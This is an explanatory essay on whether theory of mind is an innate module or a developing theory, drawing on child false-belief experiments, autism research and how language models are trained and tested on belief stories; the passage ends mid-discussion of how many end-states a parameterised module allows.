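# Whether language models' theory of mind is a fixed module or a developing theory

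## Theory of mind, the false-belief task and how language models are trained

Theory of mind is the capacity to interpret and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. For example, a man uses it when he sees his neighbour patting her pockets on the doorstep and concludes that she thinks she has lost her keys. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about the nature of this capacity. Some hold that people have an innate, specialised mechanism for it, others that children work out how minds operate and correct their ideas as they encounter new evidence. Large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now correctly answer many of the questions that psychologists wrote for children, so the disagreement extends to them.

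The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of an actor facing a problem, such as bananas out of reach or a locked cage, and then offered it several photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a key. The chimpanzee consistently chose the right photograph, and Premack and Woodruff argued that it had understood what the actor was trying to do. They used the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions. Using the phrase today does not commit anyone to the view that the capacity is literally a theory.

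Several commentators on the study, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a gap in this kind of evidence. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain the reasoning with an example. Suppose one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal searching for food. It can expect the other to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the other believes. A prediction based on the other's belief differs from one based on the facts only when the belief is false, so psychologists settled on beliefs about false beliefs as the test case.

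### The chocolate story

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment in 1983. In the story, as retold in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to the playground. While he is away, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The test question is where Maxi will look when he comes home, and the right answer is the blue cupboard, where he left the chocolate.

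Each child heard two such stories. None of the 3-to-4-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both, but 57% of the 4-to-6-year-olds and 86% of the 6-to-9-year-olds did, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. Only about a fifth of the 4-to-6-year-olds' errors involved forgetting where the object had been at first, so bad memory does not explain much of the failure. Wimmer and Perner also continued the story, with Maxi now wanting either to mislead a rival about the chocolate or to help a friend find it. Because he has the location wrong, his lie will send the rival to the real chocolate and his honest advice will send the friend to an empty cupboard. Children who had answered the first question correctly worked this out 85% of the time.

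Psychologists call this kind of test a false-belief task. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the version that became standard, in which a doll called Sally leaves an object in one place and a doll called Anne moves it.

Young children who fail usually say that Maxi will look where the chocolate actually is, rather than guessing. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* and found that preschoolers go from below chance to above chance as they get older, across countries and many versions of the task. Some versions were easier, but the effect of age remained. They concluded that children's concept of belief really changes in these years.

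The opposing reading rests on a distinction between competence (what a child knows) and performance (what the child manages to show on a task that makes other demands too). To pass, a child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Bloom and German point out that 3-year-olds also fail similarly structured problems that don't involve beliefs, such as saying where a marble is behind a screen after watching someone move a replica marble in front of it. They add that the task tests only one part of theory of mind, since 2-year-olds already gesture more to a parent who did not see where a toy went. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists beliefs as one of seven categories of theory of mind, alongside intentions, desires, emotions,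 knowledge, percepts and non-literal communication, and treats a mistake about an object's location as one of several kinds of false belief. Leslie (1994), a leading defender of the built-in mechanism, agrees that children pass the task at about 4.

### The true-belief control

In the true-belief control, the experimenter tells the same story but Maxi sees his mother move the chocolate, so the correct answer is the green cupboard. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) explain in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* that psychologists added the control for the youngest children. A 3-year-old who gets the true-belief story right and the false-belief story wrong can evidently follow the plot. For subjects who pass the false-belief story, the control checks whether they are just naming the first location every time. A child or a program that did so would get every false-belief story right without attributing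 beliefs to anyone, but would get every true-belief story wrong.

For a long time researchers rarely gave the true-belief control to older children. When they did, they found that children begin to fail it at about 4, just when they start to pass the false-belief task, and pass it again only at about 8 to 10. William Fabricius and colleagues think these children are using a shortcut. In most true-belief stories the character watches the object being moved, leaves for a moment and comes back. A child who reasons "she can't see it, so she doesn't know, so she'll get it wrong" needs no concept of belief, and will answer the false-belief story correctly but this one incorrectly.

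Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür instead attribute the failures to the question. Everyone has just watched the object move, so a 5-year-old may well suspect a trick when an adult asks where Maxi thinks it is. When the experimenter announced that some "baby questions" were coming, children passed both tasks under some conditions, though it made no difference if the person asking did not know the answer. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, then tested 165 children aged 4 to 7. In the most informative condition, the character with the true belief still left and came back, but a second character had a false belief, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask. Children using the shortcut should have failed in this condition, but the children did well.

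Fabricius replied that the older children had raised the average. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that among children who had passed a separate false-belief screening, every age group was at least 75% correct. They acknowledge that this decisive analysis was formally exploratory and that children who have the concept of belief may still use the shortcut at times. That seems to me the reasonable conclusion about children, but the shortcut remains a concern for language models, because a model that uses it may lack the concept.

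### The false-photograph control

Even with the true-belief control, passing doesn't show whether a subject understands beliefs in particular or any record that no longer matches the world. Deborah Zaitchik designed a task in 1990 to separate the two. Someone photographs a character lying on a mat. While the picture develops, a second character takes the first one's place, and the experimenter asks who will be on the mat in the picture. The task has the same structure as the chocolate story, but the outdated record is a photograph instead of Maxi's belief.

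Perner, Leekam and colleagues, in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, an unpublished manuscript, report Zaitchik's scores next to their own:

| Correct answers | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zaitchik, photograph | 31% | 61% |
| Zaitchik, false belief | 41% | 84% |
| Perner and colleagues, photograph | 37% | 56% |
| Perner and colleagues, false belief | 34% | 76% |

Perner and colleagues found almost no relation between failing one task and failing the other in the same children (a correlation of 0.15, not statistically significant), although the averages look as though one difficulty lies behind both. In a version with drawings, pointing at the back of the picture raised correct answers from 53% to 94%, but drawing attention to the person with the false belief had no such effect. They suggest that children confuse the scene in the picture with the scene in front of them, which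 is a different problem from understanding that someone has a false belief. A photograph of an earlier scene is also better described as outdated than false, because it accurately shows the moment when it was taken.

Bloom and German cite several studies in which older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief task, which suggests a difficulty with beliefs in particular. Typical 3-year-olds fail both tasks, so their results don't support that conclusion.

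### Module, theory and simulation

On the module view, people understand minds through a specialised mechanism that has limited access to information elsewhere in the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this notion of a module precise. Experience may trigger the mechanism and supply it with information, but the basic concepts of belief and desire do not come from experience.

On the theory view, which psychologists call theory-theory, children come to understand minds the way scientists develop theories, by forming explanations and revising them when evidence contradicts them. A 4-year-old, on this view, has the concept of a false belief because simpler ideas about what people want and see failed to explain what people did.

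According to a third position, simulation theory, people predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's place and using their own decision-making. It plays little part in the dispute over whether theory of mind is a module or a theory.

### Weights, training and prompts

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it calculates those probabilities from the text. If the developers publish the weights, the model is called an open-weight model.

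Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of the weights. A training program feeds in passages from an enormous collection of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than a hesitant one. No step in this process explicitly teaches the model about beliefs. If pretraining produces a grasp of minds, it does so because that grasp makes sentences about what people think and do easier to predict, though some simpler substitute might also do this.

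Post-training adjusts the weights further to shape how the model responds. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned OLMo 2, its family of open models, on demonstrations of good answers, then trained it on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could verify.

Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. These let researchers give a new test to earlier versions of a model, whereas child psychologists cannot go back and test a 4-year-old at age 2. Kouwenhoven and colleagues sampled 50 checkpoints from the pretraining of each size of OLMo 2, spaced evenly by the amount of training text, and tested them all on the same stories.

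Training changes a model's weights, and the change lasts. When somebody uses the finished model, the weights normally stay the same, and the prompt affects only how the model processes that prompt. A model that reads that Maxi was at the playground has picked up a fact about Maxi, much as a child hearing the story does, but its general way of handling minds may not have changed. A few worked examples in a prompt can have a broader effect, often changing how the model answers everything that follows, still without changing the weights (researchers call this in-context learning). So if someone says that a model has revised its picture of other minds, it matters whether the revision is in the weights or will be gone with the next prompt.

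### Reading an answer from two words

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and may not answer questions at all, so researchers often give it an unfinished sentence. In one of the stories that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. The text ends: "Ed thinks the keys are in the". The researchers compute the probability of each location word given everything before it:

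P(hall | story) and P(study | story)

The word with the higher probability counts as the model's answer. The correct answer is "hall" if Ed missed the move and "study" if he watched it. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

The raw probability of "hall" includes cases in which the text would have continued into a longer word, such as "hallway". Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore adjust this probability to account for how likely a new word is to start straight afterwards.

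The test has 192 items, made up of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether Ed sees the move, whether the last sentence has "thinks" or "goes to get", and the order in which the text mentions the two places, so always picking the most recently mentioned place doesn't help. In the true-belief version, Ed goes to the bathroom *after* watching the move. A model that treats anyone who has left the room as mistaken will get this version wrong, which makes it a better control than one in which Ed never leaves. People answered 83% of the false-belief items correctly.

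The method takes little compute and works on any checkpoint, but it is crude because it ignores the probability a model gives to other words. A model that gives "hall" 2% and "study" 1% gets the same mark as one that gives them 90% and 1%, even though the first puts 97% of its probability on other words.

### Matching behaviour and matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the disagreement over whether models "have" theory of mind comes from conflating two questions. People observe actions and infer mental states from them. The first question is whether a model reaches the same judgements as people, and the second is whether it reaches them by the same computation.

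Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with multiplication. A program could look up products in a stored table. Whenever it failed on a new pair of numbers, an engineer could add that pair, and its score would keep rising although it never multiplied anything. Something similar can happen when developers train a model on the test items it failed, which they call "training away". They also imagine a robot whose only instruction is to raise its arm to its forehead when it detects a red dot. With a dot on its head, the robot would pass the mirror test of self-recognition, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself.

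Language models can use shortcuts to answer false-belief questions without tracking what anyone believes. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, "kitchen" is a good guess about where Anne will look simply because forks tend to be in kitchens. Researchers try to detect such guesses by altering the stories. In one altered story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent. Several models that had passed the ordinary version still predicted that a character who looked at the bag would believe the label. The cause of this failure is unclear, since people also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models, and a model might have trouble with what "transparent" implies rather than with belief.

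Bloom and German thought that you could learn little from a failure on the false-belief task but a lot from a pass, and said that a chimpanzee's success would be big news. That is fair for a chimpanzee, which has not read any false-belief stories. A language model may have read a great many, so its passing is much weaker evidence.

The module and theory views disagree about where the computation came from, what other knowledge can influence it and whether evidence can change it. One can know that a child or a program expects Maxi to open the blue cupboard without knowing any of this. Hu and colleagues mention a stronger claim that one could make about a language model, that its computation is theory-like, meaning that it contains a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions and uses it to infer the likely belief from an action. Even that would not settle the matter in favour of theory-theory,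 because an innate module could contain such a model.

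## Theory of mind as a fixed module

Fodor explained what he meant by a module in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines are the same length but one has ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other has reversed ones, which make it look longer. It still looks longer after people measure both lines and believe they are equal. The visual processes that produce the illusion evidently cannot use that belief, a restriction Fodor called informational encapsulation.

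Scholl and Leslie (1999), in *Modularity, Development and 'Theory of Mind'*, treat restrictions on the flow of information as the essence of a module. These restrictions can keep outside knowledge from getting in, as with the illusion, or keep the rest of the mind from accessing anything but the module's result. Someone looking at a table, for example, sees its surfaces but has no access to the calculations that produce this perception.

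Encapsulation is one of nine features on Fodor's list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* gives in full. A module is also domain-specific, so it handles only one kind of input. Its operation is mandatory, so a person cannot choose to hear a sentence in their own language as mere noise. It works fast, partly because it uses a small store of information and starts automatically. Its output is shallow, so a visual module might produce only shapes and surfaces, which other processes then identify as the neighbour's bicycle. Brain damage can impair a module while sparing other abilities.

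A system can have some of these features without the others, and can have each to a greater or lesser degree. Fodor said that by "modular" he always meant modular "to some interesting extent". So one can ask how encapsulated theory of mind is, and which parts of it are encapsulated.

Scholl and Leslie think that theory of mind has several features of a module. Someone who sees a person running towards a departing train understands at once that the runner wants to catch it. People also find it hard to stop interpreting things this way. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric shapes, and most of them described the shapes as characters with aims. Scholl and Leslie also claim that theory of mind has a specific innate basis. They acknowledge that this is a separate claim, since a module does not have to be innate.

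### Why a child with the concept might still fail

Three-year-olds expect Maxi to look for his chocolate in the green cupboard, which is an obvious difficulty for the view that the concept of belief is innate. According to the summary in Westra's *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (2016), defenders of innateness reply that the children have the concept but make a performance error, because the task demands more attention and self-control than they can manage. Fodor and Leslie each developed a version of this reply.

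Fodor published his account in *A theory of the child's theory of mind* in 1992. In Leslie's description (*Pretending and believing*, 1994), a young child normally predicts what people will do from their desires alone. If Maxi wants the chocolate and it is in the green cupboard, the child predicts that Maxi will go to the green cupboard. Because this gives one definite answer, the child looks no further. The child considers beliefs only when the desire leaves it unclear what the person will do. Older children have more processing capacity and routinely consider both desires and beliefs.

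Surian and Leslie tested the idea with a story about pencils. Sally has three sharp pencils and a broken one. While she is in the next room, Ann sharpens the broken pencil and breaks the other three. Sally then calls out for her favourite pencil and says it's broken. Three pencils are now broken, but a child who considers what Sally believes will realise that she means the one that is now sharp. Among 3-year-olds, 48% chose it. Only about 20% chose it when Sally had stayed and watched Ann, so the children were not just picking the odd one out.

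The result supports Fodor's suggestion that ambiguity prompts children to consult beliefs, but about half of the children still chose wrongly. Three-year-olds also do no better when asked where Sally *thinks* the marble is than when asked where she will look. On Fodor's account, a child who considers the belief should answer correctly, and a direct question about the belief ought to make the child consider it. Leslie concluded that working out the content of a false belief is itself hard for young children.

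### Leslie's two-part mechanism

Leslie's account starts with pretending. A 2-year-old who watches her mother talk into a banana does not come to think that bananas are telephones. According to Leslie, the child represents four things: an agent (her mother), an attitude (pretends), an object in front of them (the banana) and a content ("it is a telephone"). The content stays separate from the child's own picture of the world, which Leslie calls decoupling, so she can reason about what follows within the pretence without taking it to be true. The same structure, with "believes" in place of "pretends", represents a mother who mistakes the banana for a telephone.

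Leslie tested how well young children follow someone else's pretence by holding a pretend birthday party with toy animals for ten children aged 26 to 36 months. He pretended to fill two toy cups from a bottle, turned one upside down and asked which cup was full and which was empty. All ten answered correctly, although both cups had been empty throughout. When he scooped a cup through a "bath" made of toy bricks and asked what was in it, nine treated the contents as water.

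Perner interprets such results more modestly, as showing that the child takes the pretender to be acting *as if* something were true, without attributing a mental state. Leslie replies that one could say the same of a 4-year-old who passes the false-belief task, since a mistaken person also acts as if something were true. This reply shows that the two cases should be held to the same standard of proof, but not that either child attributes a mental state.

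Leslie calls the system that builds these representations the theory-of-mind mechanism. It cannot solve the chocolate story by itself, and he and Laila Thaiss proposed a second component, selection processing. With Maxi, the two would work together as follows:

1. Maxi comes back for his chocolate. The theory-of-mind mechanism automatically makes possible contents for his belief available, including "it is in the green cupboard" and "it is in the blue cupboard".
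2. The mechanism favours the content that matches reality, the green cupboard. This is a sensible default, because beliefs are useful to people only if they are true, and most everyday beliefs are.
3. Selection processing inhibits the default and selects the blue cupboard, where Maxi last saw the chocolate.

On this account, a 3-year-old's theory-of-mind mechanism works, but selection processing is still too weak to overcome the default, so the child answers "the green cupboard". By age 4, selection processing is usually strong enough, though the child's concept of belief has not changed. Selection processing may be part of a general ability to suppress a tempting answer, and is probably not specific to reasoning about minds.

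The account also explains why a small change in the question helps. *"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (Leslie, 2000) describes a study in which Leslie and Surian tested children of about 3 years and 9 months. Only 30% passed when asked where Sally would look for her marble, but 83% passed when asked where she would look *first*. In the true-belief control, where the marble's first location is the wrong answer, 83% were also correct, which suggests that the word didn't simply lead children to name that location without thinking about Sally. Leslie suggests that "first" draws attention to the empty location, so the default needs less inhibition. Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie, who discovered the effect, thought the word made it clearer what the experimenter wanted to know. Both explanations imply that many children have the concept some months before they pass the standard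 task, but not that they were born with it.

More strangely, 4-year-olds who have passed a false-belief test often fail when the character also wants to avoid something. Leslie and Pamela Polizzi told them about Sally, who has to put a fish in one of two containers and wants to avoid the one with a sick kitten in it. To work out where she will put the fish, a child has to find the kitten and then shift to the other container. When Sally knows where the kitten is, this is easy, and only one child in 16 failed. When she is wrong, the child has to shift once for her false belief and again for her wish to avoid the kitten, which leads back to the container where the kitten really is. Only 38% predicted this correctly, although those who failed had all just said correctly where Sally *thought* the kitten was.

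It is puzzling that the children could not remember this answer and use it. One explanation is that the mechanism recalculates the belief whenever a child predicts an action, even when the answer is already available. Its operation would then be mandatory, which is one of the features on Fodor's list. Another is that children have difficulty returning their attention to a place they have just suppressed, as happens in experiments on vision. In a later study, 81% succeeded when the experimenter asked where Sally would go first, and Leslie thinks this favours recalculation. The experiments make a good case that inhibition limits 4-year-olds who understand belief, but they cannot establish that inhibition is all that 3-year-olds lack.

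### Autism and the false photograph

If theory of mind depends on a specialised mechanism, it should be possible to lose that mechanism and keep other abilities. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith reported an apparent case in 1985. In their study, 20% of autistic children passed the Sally and Anne task, compared with 85% of typical 4-year-olds and 86% of 10-year-olds with Down syndrome. The autistic children were 12 on average and had an average IQ of 82, compared with 64 for the children with Down syndrome.

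A child could fail the task for reasons other than trouble with beliefs. Saxe (2008) explains in *1985 paper on the theory of mind* that the child must also resist pointing to where the ball really is, and that many scientists suspected autistic children found this difficult. Leslie and Thaiss (1992) therefore used Zaitchik's photograph task, which has a similar structure but involves no beliefs.

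In one study, autistic children and typical 4-year-olds did two belief tasks and two photograph tasks. The autistic children were nearly perfect on the photograph tasks but did poorly on the belief tasks. Most of the 4-year-olds passed both. A further experiment used a map of a doll's house, with a sticker marking where a doll was before it moved. The autistic children again did better on the map than on beliefs, while the 4-year-olds did markedly better on beliefs, according to the study's abstract on PsychTable.

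Psychologists call such a pattern a double dissociation. If only the autistic children had shown a difference between the tasks, beliefs might simply be harder than maps. Since typical children showed the opposite difference, the two tasks must depend at least partly on different abilities. Leslie and Thaiss explained the results with the two components:

| Group | Theory-of-mind mechanism | Selection processing | False belief | False photograph or map |
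|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 3-year-olds | Working | Weak | Fail | Fail |
| Typical 4-year-olds | Working | Strong enough | Pass | Pass |
| Autistic children | Impaired | Strong enough | Fail | Pass |

*Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* summarises other experiments that found the autistic pattern with drawings too. The typical pattern is less secure, since the 4-year-olds' scores on beliefs and photographs did not differ significantly in Leslie and Thaiss's own data. Leslie relies on the slightly higher scores for beliefs in each of five experiments, three of them Zaitchik's, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times. He sets aside a sixth study that found no difference and two more whose tasks were less closely matched. The map experiment is better evidence than these comparisons.

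Leslie also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a large difference. A child can pick up a photograph, point to it and discuss it with her mother, but nobody can see or touch a belief. A child who learned about both by general means should therefore find photographs much easier. Typical children do not, so he infers that some mechanism draws their attention to beliefs.

### Criticism of autism as a missing module

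In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019), Gernsbacher and Yergeau dispute much of the evidence about autism. They point out that children with Down syndrome or specific language impairment also fail false-belief tasks in some studies, and that many autistic people pass. Comprehension of spoken language can account for nearly half of the variation in scores, and in several comparisons a child's vocabulary predicted success better than an autism diagnosis did. Since difficulty with communication is part of the diagnosis, a lower average score on a spoken task may not reflect difficulty reasoning about beliefs.

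They also list several studies that found no significant difference between autistic and other children on the standard task. In a related experiment, Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked children to put pictures in the right order to make a story. When the story depended on what a character did not know, autistic children did far worse than typical ones, by 1.7 standard deviations. Four other teams repeated the experiment, and their combined result was a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. This estimate is imprecise enough to allow a moderate difference, but not one as large as the original.

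Language alone does not explain the photograph results, because an experimenter tells that story aloud too. A more direct problem is that the tasks may not match. Perner and Leekam, who had found the same autistic pattern many years earlier, note in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false* that inferring a specific problem with minds requires the tasks to be equivalent except that a photograph is not mental. But the photograph is only outdated, while Maxi's belief is false, and a child could pass one task and fail the other because of this difference.

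Even a real problem with beliefs could come from early difficulties with simpler things, such as following another person's gaze. Some critics propose that these difficulties give autistic children less of the experience from which an understanding of minds develops. An older child could then fail tasks about beliefs but pass tasks about photographs without ever having had a damaged belief module. A recent brain study, *Specific brain activity during theory of mind tasks in autistic individuals* (2026), reports that areas including the temporoparietal junction (a region above and behind the ear) took less part in the autistic group's theory-of-mind network. It attributes the group's different performance to differences in how the group processes information rather than a lack of core abilities.

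LaCroix (2023) goes much further in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, calling the whole deficit account pseudoscience, partly because autistic people's own testimony contradicts it. A more modest reason to doubt that autism is a missing module is that, as Saxe notes, many autistic people learn to predict the actions correctly with training or simply with time. This could mean either that the capacity develops late or that they have found another way to make the predictions. The dissociation is still some evidence that understanding beliefs and understanding pictures draw on different abilities, at least in the children whom Leslie and Thaiss tested.

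### What develops and when it develops

Critics of the module view have often argued that children's understanding of minds develops, whereas modules do not. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, a leading theory-theorist, described modular accounts as "anti-developmental". Scholl and Leslie think this misunderstands what a module is. Even the visual system does not develop normally in an animal or child that sees nothing during a sensitive period early in life. A mature module can also keep learning from the limited information that reaches it. If language is a module, for instance, its vocabulary starts out empty and grows with experience.

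Scholl and Leslie therefore ask whether experience affects which basic concepts of belief, desire and pretence children develop, or only when they develop them. Children with several siblings pass false-belief tasks a few months earlier than only children, but they do not seem to end up with different concepts, so Scholl and Leslie regard this as an effect on timing. Some other defenders of modules allow that experience determines which of a few innate options develops, but Scholl and Leslie think the evidence doesn't require this.

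Their main evidence is that children everywhere seemed to acquire the same basic concepts at about the same age, as far as the limited cross-cultural research of the time could show. By contrast, children's ideas about astronomy vary with their culture. Leslie adds that if children learn as scientists do, they would have to be great scientists. An ordinary scientist adds to an existing framework, but a child who started without one would have to produce conceptual revolutions in several fields without any formal teaching. Every other child would also have to make the same discoveries.

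Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff reply that scientists do converge if they start with the same theories and see the same evidence in the same order. Scholl and Leslie answer that scientists converge only after long argument, whereas children never meet to persuade one another. This is true, but general learning could still produce much the same concepts in every culture. People everywhere look for things where they last saw them, and a child has years of such evidence about a fairly small number of basic principles.

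The distinction between which concepts develop and when they develop is still useful, because it shows which findings would count against a fixed module. A community whose children grew up with a radically different basic concept of an agent, or none, would be evidence against one, but children acquiring the usual concepts earlier or later would not. But a modularist could classify every effect of experience as an effect on timing, so the claim is testable only if someone says beforehand which concepts are supposed to be fixed.

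Scholl and Leslie defend a module only for "early" theory of mind, by analogy with early vision, the first stages of visual processing. What people see depends partly on what they know, so a doctor notices a fracture on an X-ray that a patient misses, but the early stages may still be encapsulated from that knowledge. Similarly, adults' views about witchcraft or karma differ greatly between cultures, but Scholl and Leslie regard these views as later uses of the basic concepts. A later theory can also override the module's output without altering it, much as someone who measures two lines with a ruler can override the impression that one is longer.

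### The objection from world knowledge

The hardest problem for the module view comes from Fodor's own work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he confined modules to relatively low-level systems. He thought the central systems, which people use to reason and decide what to believe, could not be encapsulated, because almost anything a person knows may be relevant to a conclusion.

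Attributing beliefs seems to be a task for a central system. Suppose that Maxi's mother always moves the chocolate when the weather is hot, and today is hot. Maxi may expect to find it in the green cupboard even though he did not see her move it, but he may not if he has heard that she is ill in bed. Facts about the weather, illness or the melting point of chocolate can change the right answer, and nobody could list in advance every fact that might matter. A mechanism would often be wrong if it ignored these facts, but it would not be encapsulated if it consulted all of them.

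Currie and Sterelny, in *How to Think about the Modularity of Mind Reading*, accept this reasoning but leave room for a smaller module. They propose an encapsulated mechanism between perception and belief that marks socially important features of a scene. It might register that a woman is looking at the door. People use these markers to work out what others think, but they also draw on everything else they know. Other critics go further and argue that general abilities, combined with low-level specialised mechanisms like this one, can explain all the evidence for a belief module.

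Scholl and Leslie, who defend a modular view, accept that theory of mind as a whole is unencapsulated. They say the interesting question is whether any significant part of it is modular. Their module supplies the concept of belief and a first guess, which the rest of the mind can correct using knowledge of things like the weather and the mother's habits. Leslie also points out that people have to interpret one another at the speed of conversation. They don't have time to consult everything they know, so a mechanism that uses limited information and is usually right would be valuable.

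This reply defends the claim that part of theory of mind is modular, but that part may be quite small. In the chocolate story, the module's default answer is wrong, and the correct one depends on remembering what Maxi saw. If the module proposes the blue cupboard as a candidate, it needs access to the child's memory of earlier events. If selection processing searches memory for it, as Leslie described in 1994, then finding the false belief depends in large part on a general system. The remaining disagreement with Currie and Sterelny is over whether the encapsulated part already produces the thought that Maxi *believes* something, or only cues that the rest of the mind uses to reach that thought.

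Defenders of the module view could also drop the requirement of encapsulation. *Modularity in cognition*, which defends the evolutionary psychologists' use of the term, argues that their notion of modularity is based on functional specialisation, meaning that a mechanism is adapted to a particular job. A system for understanding minds could be specialised in this sense and still draw on any amount of outside knowledge. The objection then has little force, but the module view also differs little from theory-theory, since a system open to all the evidence could use that evidence to revise its concept of belief.

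## Modules that experience shapes

A fixed module would explain why children everywhere seem to end up with the same basic ideas about minds. But some specialised abilities turn out differently depending on where a child grows up. Italian speakers can say *parla* ("speaks") without "she", while English speakers have to include the pronoun, and children learn their own language's rule without being taught.

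Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky explain this with an innate Universal Grammar, which contains principles common to all languages and a set of parameters. A parameter is a choice that the principles leave open, with a few possible values fixed in advance. The null-subject parameter, for instance, determines whether a sentence can do without its subject. A child doesn't have to invent the rule, because the sentences she hears only have to select one of the values. (Engineers also call a neural network's weights parameters, but training can move a weight to practically any value.)

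### Segal's switch

Segal (1996) applies this idea to the understanding of minds in *The modularity of theory of mind*. He distinguishes a synchronic module, which explains what someone can do at a given time, from a diachronic module, which explains how the ability develops. Scholl and Leslie suggest thinking of a diachronic module as a box that takes in experience and produces another module. For example, the device that lets children acquire language would be a diachronic module that produces a synchronic one, the adult grammar.

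Segal used "synchronic" and "diachronic" for two ways of looking at a capacity, at one moment or over time. Scholl and Leslie use them for two kinds of mechanism. They call a module diachronic only if experience sets its parameters, which excludes one that simply matures, however slowly. Their stricter usage is more helpful here because almost every ability develops over time, but only some take different forms depending on experience.

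Segal's account needs a parameter that could apply to minds, and he found one in Josef Perner's work on 3-year-olds. Perner and two colleagues had proposed that these children do not yet have the concept of belief, only a vaguer one, "prelief", which covers both pretending and believing. A child with this concept can see that a mother talking into a banana is acting as if it were a telephone, but cannot tell whether she is pretending or mistaken. At about 4, according to Perner, children realise that prelief does not explain what people do, and they replace it with separate concepts of pretence and belief.

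Segal accepts this sequence but describes the change as a switch from "prelief" to "belief" inside a diachronic module. He says the process is "rather like developing a theory on the basis of evidence", and that one might even think scientific theories develop the same way. This makes his account attractive to anyone who wants both an innate structure and a child who responds to evidence, but also hard to distinguish from theory-theory.

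### Objections to the switch

Scholl and Leslie object that a parameter is useful only when development can end in more than one way. The null-subject parameter has to be open at birth because a baby may grow up among speakers of Italian or of English. No known community has adults with prelief instead of belief. Prelief is at most a stage toward a single result, and a developmental stage does not require a parameter. Puberty, for example, changes children without their surroundings selecting one of several possible kinds of adult body. A concept of belief that matured at about age 4 would produce the same sequence as Segal's switch.

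Segal allowed that an internal clock might move the switch. Scholl and Leslie reply that this removes the reason for having a parameter, which was to let experience determine the result. They are right about this switch. Other parameters remain possible, but anyone arguing for them would have to start with communities whose basic concepts of mind differ.

The theory-theorists Gopnik and Meltzoff raise a separate objection to modular accounts in general, asking why evolution would give children a wrong concept and then replace it. In *Theory Theory To The Max*, a review of Gopnik and Meltzoff's book, Stich and Nichols (1998) reply that temporary structures are common in development. For example, primate embryos have structures resembling gills, which later disappear. They suggest that an inaccurate early module could similarly be left over from an ancestor's adult form. Biologists would now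 say that embryos resemble their ancestors' embryos more than the adults, but the reply depends only on the fact that bodies often build structures and later replace them, as with milk teeth.

Scholl and Leslie also doubt that 3-year-olds have prelief. Their main evidence comes from the Smarties task, in which a child sees a sweet tube, says it contains Smarties and then discovers pencils inside. When asked what they first thought was in the tube, most 3-year-olds answer "pencils". Freeman and Lacohée (1995), in *Making explicit 3-year-olds' implicit competence with their own false beliefs*, found that the children still had a memory of their first belief but could not retrieve it under the usual procedure. Reminding them of a picture they had briefly held helped them retrieve it.

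Freeman and Lacohée then asked the children whether they had really believed what they reported thinking or had only been pretending. Most of those who correctly remembered thinking "Smarties" said they had really believed it, while most of those who wrongly claimed to have thought "pencils" said they had only been pretending. It is hard to see why the two groups would answer so differently if the children had a single concept for believing and pretending.

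The result is good evidence that the children who remembered correctly could tell pretending from believing. The other children's answers are harder to interpret, since they had neither believed nor pretended that there were pencils in the tube. They may have said "pretending" as a convenient way to take back an answer that seemed wrong. Perner and his colleagues had also reported experiments in which 3-year-olds failed to make the distinction. Still, the result is evidence against any account that requires *all* 3-year-olds to lack it. Leslie avoids this problem by treating pretending and believing as separate basic concepts from the start, neither of which the child builds from anything simpler.

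### How a module can become a theory

Prelief and belief give a module just two possible settings, but nothing limits a module to one parameter. If it has *k* parameters with two values each, and they vary independently, the number of possible end-states is 2 multiplied by itself *k* times:

N = 2ᵏ

Three parameters with two values each give 8 end-states, and 20 give 1,048,576. The number grows even faster when each parameter can take more values. Stich and Nichols calculate that 15 parameters with three values each give 14,348,907 end-states, and 25 give 847,288,609,443.

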